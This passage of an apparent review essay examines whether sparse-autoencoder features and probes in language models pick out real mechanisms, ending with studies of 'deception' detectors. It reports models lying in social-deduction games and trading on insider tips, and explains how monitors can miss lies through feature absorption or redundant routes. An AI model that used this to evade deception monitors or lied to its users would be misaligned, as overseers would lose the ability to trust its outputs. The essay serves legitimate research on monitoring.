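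These decompositions are intuitive but incomplete, accounting for about 55% of the variance in the directions. When GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, saw only the labels of the parts, it picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time. Guessing would score 20%, but the four wrong candidates were chosen at random, so they were usually unrelated to the right one and easy to rule out.

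A model does not necessarily compute a feature from the parts into which its direction can be divided, just as a road can run north-east without first going north. GPT-2 might build "Einstein" out of "scientist" and "German", or it might retrieve "Einstein" as a unit that happens to resemble both. Researchers could test this by removing only the "German" part and checking whether the model still completes sentences about Einstein's physics but gets his birthplace wrong.

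Leask and colleagues studied two small models and did not test very large dictionaries. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

### Changing only the random seed

Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features even when their dictionaries are the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed, the number that determines an autoencoder's random starting weights.

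They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by its direction $d_i$ and matching by its weights $w_i$ both gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

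Some of the missing features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A researcher who had used the other seed would probably not have found the Supreme Court feature.

These percentages also depend on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose used the TopK design. Autoencoders with the penalty on total strength were more stable, and earlier studies had found that smaller dictionaries of that type shared more than 90% of their features between seeds. More training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of the features the model truly uses.

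Both dictionaries describe the same network, so every difference between them comes from the autoencoder. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the model has a definite set of units that neither dictionary fully recovers.

### Which features come back?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match for each feature. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, but few features were near this average. Many recurred in almost every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

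Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features in one test and four times as many unstable ones in another, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. Many unstable features therefore seem to respond to fragments of words and punctuation.

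Even the unstable features may reflect something in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the individual directions an autoencoder finds change with the seed but together cover the same region of the activation space, much as two grids drawn at different angles can cover the same map. As evidence, a classifier they trained to recognize unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. But the region's effective size is around 60% of the available dimensions, so some of the overlap between seeds would occur by chance.

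For someone choosing a feature to monitor, a useful and fairly easy check is whether the feature recurs across training seeds. If a "deception" feature appears with one seed and disappears with the next, the label describes a result of one training run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good functional behaviour in a dictionary does not guarantee reproducible features.

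But a feature that recurs can still be wrong in the same way every time. All 96 autoencoders had the same design and the same pressure to keep few features active. If that pressure moves "starts with S" into the feature for "short", it can do so with every seed. Averaging over seeds reduces random errors but not systematic ones like this.

### Do features form hierarchies?

People who are used to sorting things into broad and narrow categories may see no reason to choose one level of detail, since a good dictionary could have both a "tennis" feature and a "tennis racket" feature under it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a hierarchy would require. One feature should be more specific than the other. Whenever "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" should be active too, usually at least as strongly. When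 "tennis" is active, at least one of its narrower features should often be active too.

They compared six types of autoencoder on activations from three models that process images. Using 500,000 images, they linked two features if one was usually active when the other was, and then scored the resulting hierarchies on another 500,000 images.

Many of the groups made sense. In one autoencoder, the "birds" group included several kinds of bird, with chickens divided into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also included angels. For the standard TopK design, about a third of the features fitted into a hierarchy, and features lower in the hierarchy were generally more specific. But most designs produced only two levels, and the strengths of broad and narrow features were often inconsistent.

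Researchers developed some of the designs, called *Matryoshka* autoencoders after the Russian nesting dolls, partly to prevent absorption. In one version, a small group of features has to rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on. A general feature in the smallest group can't rely on a feature outside the group to represent "short", because the group has to rebuild the activation without that feature.

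Nesting reduced absorption in Grandien and colleagues' tests, but the version with nested groups produced mostly abstract features, with little difference in specificity between levels. Another version, which nests the number of active features instead, did better, and about a third of the features in its hierarchy were at the third level or deeper. A design with a fixed, built-in hierarchy did badly. Its broad and narrow features were active together, but the features meant to be narrow were no more specific than the broad ones.

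Both Matryoshka versions still had what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which a broad feature becomes weaker as a narrower one becomes stronger. If this also happens in language models, a monitor that raises an alarm only when the "deception" feature is strongly active could miss an obvious phishing email, because a strong "phishing" feature would weaken the "deception" feature.

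Grandien and colleagues found similar results for all three image models, so they blame the training of the autoencoders. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, since the three models may share weaknesses. They also used a single method to build nearly all the hierarchies, and they did not test on text.

One of their examples does seem to reveal something about a model. An autoencoder trained on CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, grouped images of swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables under "pool". These images look very different, but English uses the same word for a swimming pool and the game of pool. The category probably comes from CLIP's training on language, and a researcher who studied only the pictures would be unlikely to propose it.

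### Can several levels of detail be correct?

Sometimes there is no single correct number of features. Researchers had described certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, as separate detectors for curves at different angles. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, found that these neurons all draw on one continuous structure in the activations. Researchers could therefore count either a feature for each angle or one feature with an adjustable angle.

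Fel and colleagues found this structure with a dictionary made of small blocks of directions, in which each block can represent a circle or another curved shape. On artificial activations built from known shapes, block dictionaries recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a standard TopK autoencoder, which broke the shapes into pieces. The way the artificial data were built suited the block design, so the comparison shows what a standard autoencoder does to such shapes if a model has them, but not how many of a language model's concepts take this form.

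Both levels of detail are useful for base64 because each supports a prediction that the other does not. The broad category predicts that more base64 will follow, and the narrower category "digit in base64" predicts that the next token will not be a digit. There is therefore no need to decide which is the true feature. Pluralists about mental categories take a similar view of "memory" and "episodic memory".

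Some levels are still better than others. In Smith's example, suppose researchers change the colour direction from blue to red and the network treats every shape as red from then on. The six parts are enough to explain this without the nine combinations. But if the network had learned a rule that applies only to blue squares, "blue square" would also be a category it uses in its computation. The network would receive the same coloured shapes in both cases and might have the same dictionary, but its later computation would differ.

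A model could likewise have a general direction for deception that affects how it writes any lie, along with separate directions for phishing and forgery that affect the details. "Deception" and "phishing" would then both be accurate labels. Or it could have only the separate directions, with nothing in common except that people call them all "deception". A dictionary of one size can make the first case look like the second by absorbing the general direction into the narrower features.

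## Do mental functions map one to one onto mechanisms?

If a model's directions for phishing and forgery have nothing in common, the model has two mechanisms for what people call one function. Biologists call it degeneracy when different mechanisms can produce the same function or behaviour. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) illustrates it with the genetic code. Cells build proteins by reading RNA three letters at a time. There are 64 three-letter combinations but only 20 amino acids, so several combinations can code for the same one. UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all produce serine, so a mutation in the last letter of any of them still gives serine.

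The converse is reuse, in which one component serves several functions. A likely example is the anterior insula, which is active in nearly every kind of task. Where degeneracy and reuse occur together, the mapping between functions and components is many-to-many. Piai and colleagues give this as one reason neuroscientists still have not agreed on a cognitive ontology.

### Degeneracy and reuse in the brain

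Degeneracy can occur within one person or between people. Ozkirli and colleagues cite studies in which people used different strategies for the same working-memory task and relied on different brain regions. They also mention people who lived normally with large parts of the brain missing, for example because of a build-up of fluid, and found out about it by accident.

The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston used degeneracy to explain how people can keep or recover an ability after brain damage. Suppose that either of two brain systems, A and B, is enough for reading. A patient who loses only one of them can still read, but a patient who loses both can't. A researcher who saw one patient without A and another without B, but nobody without both, might conclude that neither system is involved in reading.

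Piai and colleagues cite a review by Roger and colleagues as evidence that functions overlap. The review used Neurosynth to compare brain maps for language and memory. The two maps had a correlation of 0.37 and overlapped mainly in working memory.

Researchers disagree about what to do with such findings. Michael Anderson, who argues that the brain routinely reuses regions across tasks, distinguishes three positions. Conservatives think small changes to the list of functions will produce a cleaner mapping. He puts Price and Friston in this group because they proposed in 2005 using brain data to help break mental processes into more basic operations. Moderates also expect a one-to-one mapping eventually, but would use brain data to merge or eliminate whole categories. Radicals expect few one-to-one mappings and want very different categories derived from the brain. Piai and colleagues polled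 their workshop audience on these positions and found no consensus.

### Wrong categories, wrong components, or neither

A many-to-many mapping may mean that the categories of mental function are wrong. Psychologists group visual illusions into illusions of size, contrast, orientation and texture. Ozkirli and colleagues report that a person who is highly susceptible to one size illusion is not especially likely to be susceptible to another. Size illusions may therefore not share a single process that could be mapped to a brain region. Some researchers reported a link between susceptibility to size illusions and the surface area of the primary visual cortex, but a later study failed to replicate it.

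The choice of components may also be wrong. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the parts of language models that matter for six tasks. In Google's Gemma 2 models, any two tasks shared between 62% and 100% of their large components, according to one method. Two quite different tasks, one on logic and one on picking the right name, used exactly the same ones. When the components were single neurons, the overlap was at most 19% in any model, except between two closely related tasks. A large component contains many neurons, so two tasks can share the component without sharing many of the neurons in it.

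The classifications of mental functions and of mechanisms may both be sound even if they don't map one to one. Doctors classify illnesses by organ and by cause. Tuberculosis can attack the lungs or the bones, and lungs can have infections or tumours, so the two classifications cut across each other. Both are useful, because knowing the organ helps predict the symptoms and knowing the cause helps predict which drug will work. Khalidi accepts that genuine kinds can cross-cut like this.

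A tangled mapping doesn't show which of these explanations is right. But researchers can change the categories or the components and see whether the mapping becomes simpler, as it did with the neurons in Gemma 2. If it doesn't, they can still check whether each classification supports predictions of its own.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Degeneracy is easier to study in a small network whose task has an exact mathematical description. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. For example, $10 + 3 = 1$ on a 12-hour clock. Their networks used 59 numbers, but 12 are enough to explain the two algorithms the paper describes.

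Both algorithms start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle, with each number 30° further round than the last. The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles. For 10 and 3, these are 300° and 90°, which add up to 390°, or 30° after a full turn. That is the position of 1. Since the network stores positions as coordinates, it has to multiply them to add the angles:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

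A network's attention part can do this kind of multiplication.

The *pizza* algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point lies in the direction of 15° from the centre. The halfway point for 0 and 1 lies in the same direction but further out, and the one for 6 and 7 lies exactly opposite, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1, and their halfway points lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the point is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for a feed-forward layer to compute because $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$.

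The pizza algorithm can't distinguish between pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because the halfway point of every such pair is the centre. On a 12-number circle, for example, 4 and 10 are opposite each other and add up to 2, while 5 and 11 are also opposite but add up to 4. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, although some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders.

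The two algorithms therefore predict different outputs. Let $c$ be a candidate answer, $p$ the number of numbers and $k$ a whole number that sets their order around the circle. The scores that one circle gives to $c$ are:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi k}{p}(a-b)\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)\right)$$

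The extra factor in the pizza formula makes the score weaker when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed to weight all inputs equally. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. When reduced to its three main circles, this network got 91.4% of answers right, while the network with ordinary attention got all of them right. Both networks were perfect when intact, so their accuracy did not distinguish them.

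Networks with stronger attention were more likely to use the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to it. Some networks seemed to use a mixture of algorithms. "Modular addition" correctly describes what all these networks do, but someone who had studied one of them could wrongly predict the effect of removing part of another.

### Is it really two algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later challenged the distinction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each neuron in the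 networks responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on one circle, and only the correct answer fits the groups from all the circles.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They examined how groups of first-layer neurons arranged the pairs of numbers in a "clock" and a "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both networks arranged them in a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm would. The neurons in both were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing sign of the pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two types of attention gave almost indistinguishable results.

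This is strong evidence that the networks are more alike than they first seemed. But Zhong and colleagues found a difference in the outputs. They measured whether the score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means that it doesn't. The value was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. Whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail the description includes. Piai and colleagues raise the same problem for language and memory. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that researchers lack a precise definition of a valid interpretation, and they study how to decide whether two models share an interpretation.

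### Many explanations of one network

Even a single network can have many explanations that fit perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied very small networks, including one that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They looked for every circuit in that network, meaning every part that could do the task alone, and found 85 that did it perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 possible interpretations each, or roughly 45,000 in total.

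A circuit can have several interpretations because different logical steps lead to the same result. For example, XOR can be correctly defined as "one or the other, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues also started with candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their steps, finding 159 perfect matches. Larger networks had more explanations.

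The network's weights are fixed, and it does the same arithmetic every time it sees the same input. The 45,000 explanations of how it computes XOR all pass because the usual tests are too weak to single one out. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Any explanation that works may be enough for prediction or control, but showing that a model computes with "deception" would require a test that can reject rival explanations.

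Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". They searched for a small set of connections that could do this alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. Of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, the first set had 1,158 and the second had 1,289, and the two shared only 96. The model got all the test sentences right with either set when every other connection was set to zero.

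Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model's normal operation, but their results give some reason for caution. When they removed only the first set of connections, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though the model still had 1,193 of the 1,289 connections in the second set. So although the second set works alone, it doesn't preserve accuracy when the first is removed, perhaps because the 96 shared connections are essential or because the rest of the model interferes. The search also rewarded sets whose removal harmed performance. The experiment shows that either set is sufficient in an artificial state, but not that GPT-2 ordinarily uses both.

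Other components of GPT-2 do behave like the spare system in a patient who can still read. In earlier work described by Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that are mostly inactive until researchers remove the heads that normally supply the name, and then take over. If a model had a spare route to deceptive answers, removing a "deception" direction might not reduce those answers, even if the direction had been contributing to them. A monitor trained on one route could also miss deceptive answers produced by the other.

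A single task name can cover several mechanisms too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another. Each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. A circuit for one kind of lie may therefore be a poor guide to other kinds, even within the same benchmark.

### Brain-scan methods applied to language models

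Neuroscientists often find the regions for a function with a localizer, a pair of tasks that should differ only in that function. They compare activity during the two tasks and keep the regions where it differs most. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied two localizers to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images.

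One localizer was for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. It compared ten stories about someone with a false belief to ten about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. Both kinds involve outdated information, but only the false-belief stories involve what someone thinks. The other localizer compared hard arithmetic to easy arithmetic. In people, this contrast identifies the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions that become more active as many kinds of task get harder.

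For each localizer, Jamaa and colleagues set the most active 1% of units to zero and gave the model multiple-choice tests of the matching ability. As controls, they did the same with random units and with the least active 1%. Removing the most active units did not hurt performance significantly more than the controls did. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units hurt performance the most. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the arithmetic units hurt performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

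The method is a more likely explanation for this last result than the categories, because the localizers had already failed to find units that mattered more than random ones for their own tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence that, for example, the model uses one general ability for sums and for stories. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied stories and problems, and looking inside each layer instead of only at its output. The least active units may also have been a poor control. A unit's output can be negative, so the lowest value may be far from zero, and setting it to zero could be a large change.

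A different way of choosing units gave a much clearer result. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as $86 + 15$ and $86 + 16$. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activity between the two problems by an estimate of how strongly it affects the answer. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks and replaced their activity with their activity on the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks from the same domain, such as social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. For the social-reasoning neurons, the drops were 7.9% and 2.0%.

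Han and colleagues used different models and tasks, so the comparison isn't exact. But their result fits Templeton and colleagues' Kobe Bryant example, in which the most active features were mostly not the most influential ones. Localizers select units by activity, so the failure of a localizer for "deception" would be weak evidence about whether a model has a mechanism for deception.

### Where did NeuroCogMap get its capabilities?

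Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, tried to map a whole model, Gemma 2 2B. They grouped sparse-autoencoder features that responded to similar texts into 270 "parcels", a term neuroscientists use for divisions of the cortex. A language model then described each parcel from the examples that activated it most. One parcel is named "Contradiction Analysis". Finally, they linked the parcels to 45 cognitive capabilities.

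Some of the evidence for the map is good. On 40 datasets the team had set aside, the descriptions predicted parcel activity better than descriptions of random groups of features did. Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability also reduced the probability of correct answers on tests of that capability more than suppressing unrelated parcels did.

Sun and colleagues, however, took the names of the capabilities from research papers, not from the model. They collected 5,683 papers about language models from AI conferences between 2023 and 2025, extracted the terms for abilities, and merged those that meant much the same thing. They then matched each capability to the tests the papers had used to measure it. The list therefore reflects what AI researchers have chosen to measure. It includes "robustness", which means staying reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile. Robustness is a sensible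 goal for an engineer, but it isn't obviously a single thing that a model does.

Human language also affected the rest of the map. Half of the score linking a parcel to a capability came from the similarity between their written descriptions. The other half combined the parcel's activity on the relevant tests with the effect of strengthening or suppressing it. The team had therefore chosen the links partly for such effects, which makes the suppression result less surprising. The number of parcels also depended partly on a language model's ratings of how good and how distinct the descriptions were.

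NeuroCogMap doesn't assume a one-to-one mapping, since each capability has a weighted set of parcels and a parcel can belong to several sets. This is realistic, but it also means that almost any list of capabilities could be mapped this way, just as Hermann could find a brain region for each of Kant's categories.

Sun and colleagues do not equate the capabilities they describe with human faculties. For example, a person has to remember a list of words to repeat it later, while a language model may still have the list in its input. The same test could therefore measure a person's memory but a model's ability to look something up.

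Researchers could test how much the 45 capability names contribute by keeping the same parcels and tests but grouping the tests by topic or answer format instead. They would link the parcels to these new groups in the same way, then suppress the linked parcels on tests they had not used to build either map. If "multiple choice" turned out to be as selective as "language understanding", the parcels would still be real groups of features, but we would have no reason to think that the model divides its work into the capabilities on the list.

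## Do "deception" features track deception?

Developers look for deception inside models because they want to prevent it. But deception, like "robustness", may not be a single thing that a model does. Even between two people, it has several parts.

Suppose a man selling a car tells a buyer that it has never been damaged, though he knows it was in a crash. His statement is false, he believes the opposite, the buyer depends on him for information, and he wants to mislead her. He could also deceive her without saying anything false, by praising the new tyres whenever she asked about damage.

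A feature could register one of these parts and miss the rest:

| Part of deception | What a feature could register | Innocent text that might also activate it |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statement | A claim that conflicts with known facts or earlier text | An honest mistake |
| Contrary belief | A conflict between the claim and what the model would otherwise say | A sarcastic remark |
| Audience | What another person knows or believes | A lesson for beginners |
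| Intention to mislead | A plan that works only if someone is fooled | The plot of a spy novel |

A feature could also register none of these and respond only to the topic, for example whenever a text mentions fraud. When Templeton and colleagues named their features in Claude 3 Sonnet, they warned against confusing knowledge of lies with lying. Researchers needed models that lied to test whether such features are active during lying, and two teams used games to get models to lie.

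### Lies in a game of secret roles

In *The Secret Agenda*, Caleb DeLeeuw and three co-authors adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which one of two teams hides its identity. They gave each model an invented transcript of the earlier rounds and cast it as the leader of the hidden team. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. The model would probably have lost the game if it had told the truth. The rules included a law against lying, but the incoming president could pardon anyone who broke it.

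All 38 models lied at least once, although some had only two trials. All six models that played a version with snails and slugs also lied at least once, so the political theme was not the cause.

The team then checked a public dictionary of features for Google's Gemma models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. Since the game involves secret roles, that feature may have been responding to the game itself. Checking whether it is just as active when a model confesses would help settle this.

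These results count against the state reading of the labels, on which an active "deception" feature means the model is deceiving. If a model playing its part in a game isn't really deceiving anyone, the labels could still be right, but then the game provides no examples of deception to test them on. The results are easier to reconcile with the response reading, because the sentence "I am a Liberal" isn't about deception. A narrower feature, perhaps one for party games, could also have absorbed the general deception feature.

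DeLeeuw and colleagues also tested the role reading by steering Llama 3.3 70B with features from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They tried more than 100 features with labels related to deception. Even with these turned down as far as the tool allowed, a model they had cast as the "Slugmaster" kept saying "I am a Snail". Turning them up didn't stop the lies either. As a comparison, they turned down a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas. Because the tool could remove a topic, its failure to stop the lying is more informative, although the model may have had another way to produce the same lie.

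Their second task seemed to go better. They gave 149 prompts to Llama 70B in which it worked as a trader and could profit from inside information. They sorted the responses into trades, refusals, and responses that found the trade but didn't make it. When they compared feature activity during trades and refusals, without relying on the features' labels, the two groups separated clearly in the plots.

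The team presents this as a separation between deceptive and compliant responses, but a trader can break the rules without lying to anyone. The features that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that makes a trade contains trading instructions and a refusal usually doesn't, so trading features would separate the groups even if the model had no representation of deception. To test for deception, the team would have needed to compare traders who lied about the tip with traders who admitted using it.

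### Impostors and crewmates

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a longer game in which models play against one another. Five crewmates complete tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to eliminate them without being caught. Between rounds, the players discuss whom they suspect and vote someone out. The models received the rules but were not advised to lie. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then rated every move for lying and for deception.

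Golechha and Garriga-Alonso count a statement as deceptive if it aims to mislead, whether or not it is false. An impostor who truthfully describes someone else's movements to change the subject deceives without lying.

They trained linear probes on Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, using data from outside the game. In one dataset, the model was instructed to pretend to be honest or dishonest when answering factual questions. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One probe scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

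The probe scored only 0.65 on the players' actions alone, most of which were silent, such as moving to another room. It scored 0.98 on speech and 1.00 when given the system prompt as well, which would be unsurprising if that prompt states the player's role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their probes might work by recognising words associated with impostors.

They also tested labelled features in Llama 3.3 70B, again from Goodfire. They chose features whose activity differed most between the honest and dishonest answers to factual questions, then checked how well each one separated impostors from crewmates:

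| Label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The lowest score, 0.182, means that the feature was more active for the crewmate than for the impostor in about 82% of comparisons. It therefore distinguishes the two roles nearly as well as "Acts of deception and dishonesty", but in the opposite direction. Crewmates have good reason to talk about who might be lying, so a feature for that topic would be more active for them. The response reading of its label could be correct, but a monitor that treated the label as meaning "this player is lying" would mostly flag honest players.

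The feature for acts of deception looks more promising, but the test compared its activity with the player's role rather than with individual lies. Impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust, so a feature that stayed active throughout an impostor's turns would score well even if it didn't distinguish lies from true statements. A better test would compare the feature's activity on lies and true statements from the same player.

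Steering with either of the two best features failed to make the impostors honest. The impostors played as usual under weak steering and began to hallucinate under strong steering. However, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, in the same game with the same model, steering only the impostors with an honesty vector raised the crewmates' win rate from about 49% to about 95% with one method and 80% with another.

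Llama therefore has at least one direction that changes how impostors play, although steering the labelled features didn't change it. This is better evidence for a role reading of "honesty" than the features provide for "deception". But the number of games won is an indirect measure of honesty, since a timid or helpful impostor would also lose. Clumsy play is a less likely explanation, because the methods caused no measurable loss of capability. It would be useful to test whether a vector for cooperativeness has the same effect.

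### Sarcasm, rehearsals and other innocent falsehoods

A detector can also fire when nobody is deceiving anyone. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) wrote honest texts that resemble deception and ran them through two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B. One probe was trained on pairs of instructions to complete a fact honestly or deceptively, and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

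| Honest text | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, rehearsing a line | 87–100% |
| An alien describing Earth, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% for the instruction probe, 96% for the role-play probe |

In the rehearsal test, the model plays an actor whose character is making an excuse for late work. It recites the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", as instructed. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes don't detect an intention to deceive, which seems right for these two probes.

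The results would look better under a narrower label, such as "false statement". A model that gives a silly answer in a game of wrong answers probably has the information to recognise it as wrong, so a probe with that label would be correct to fire. But the label doesn't explain why the instruction probe rarely fired on the peasant's mistaken beliefs, which are also false.

The translation test is some evidence in the probes' favor. When the model translated an employee's false excuse for a day off into Spanish, the probes usually did not fire, so deceptive content alone was not enough to trigger them. But the model also added comments, such as a note about the tone of the translation. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's score over the whole response, so these comments may have diluted a signal from the lie.

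An experiment in *AgentDecept* (2026) shows even more directly that a detector can score well without reading the activations of the model that lied. The experiment took records of Google's Gemini working as an agent and replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation (evasive or ambiguous answers) read GLM's activations, and the falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979.

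GLM was only processing a record of what Gemini had done, so the probe can't have detected an intention in GLM to mislead Gemini's users. It picked up signs of falsification in the text, as we would expect on the response reading. Despite its high AUROC, the probe missed many falsified records when false alarms were kept low. It caught 57% of them with false alarms limited to 2% of neutral turns, and 19% with a limit of 1%. Where lies are rare, most alarms could still be false even at those limits.

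### Stick insects, dogs and chimpanzees

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples don't yet exist for *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

Research on animals provides a scale for deception. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog may learn to whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, because whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Only the poker player is clearly deceiving strategically, but the dog's behaviour can look much the same from outside. One test is to see what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way,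 it has probably learned a habit and isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

The same doubt applies to a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It is probably producing a trained response without aiming to make Alice believe anything in particular. Smith and colleagues warn that such reflexes may have little in common internally with strategic deception, so a detector that works on one could fail on the other.

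Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. One benchmark casts the model as a secret agent who must report to the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins before insisting that everything was secure. This would count as dishonest under the benchmark's rules. But when Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts of this kind, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The transcript in *The Secret Agenda* has a similar weakness, because the other players were only lines of text and the model had nobody to deceive.

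A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty getting Gemini to drop the claim. The effect was much weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They suggest that the plain instruction changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" would have been a sincere mistake.

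Even a deliberately wrong answer may not be an attempt to deceive. In another test, a user announced a harmful plan and asked a question whose answer would help with it, allowing only a one-letter reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then said it had done so on purpose. A dataset that recorded only the letter would label this a lie, even though Gemma had disclosed what it did.

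Poorly written tests make the labels even less reliable. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios, and found that in 27 of them at least one version of the prompt didn't give the model the information it was supposed to be hiding. One prompt asked the model to present a certificate for a charitable donation but didn't tell it that nobody had made the donation.

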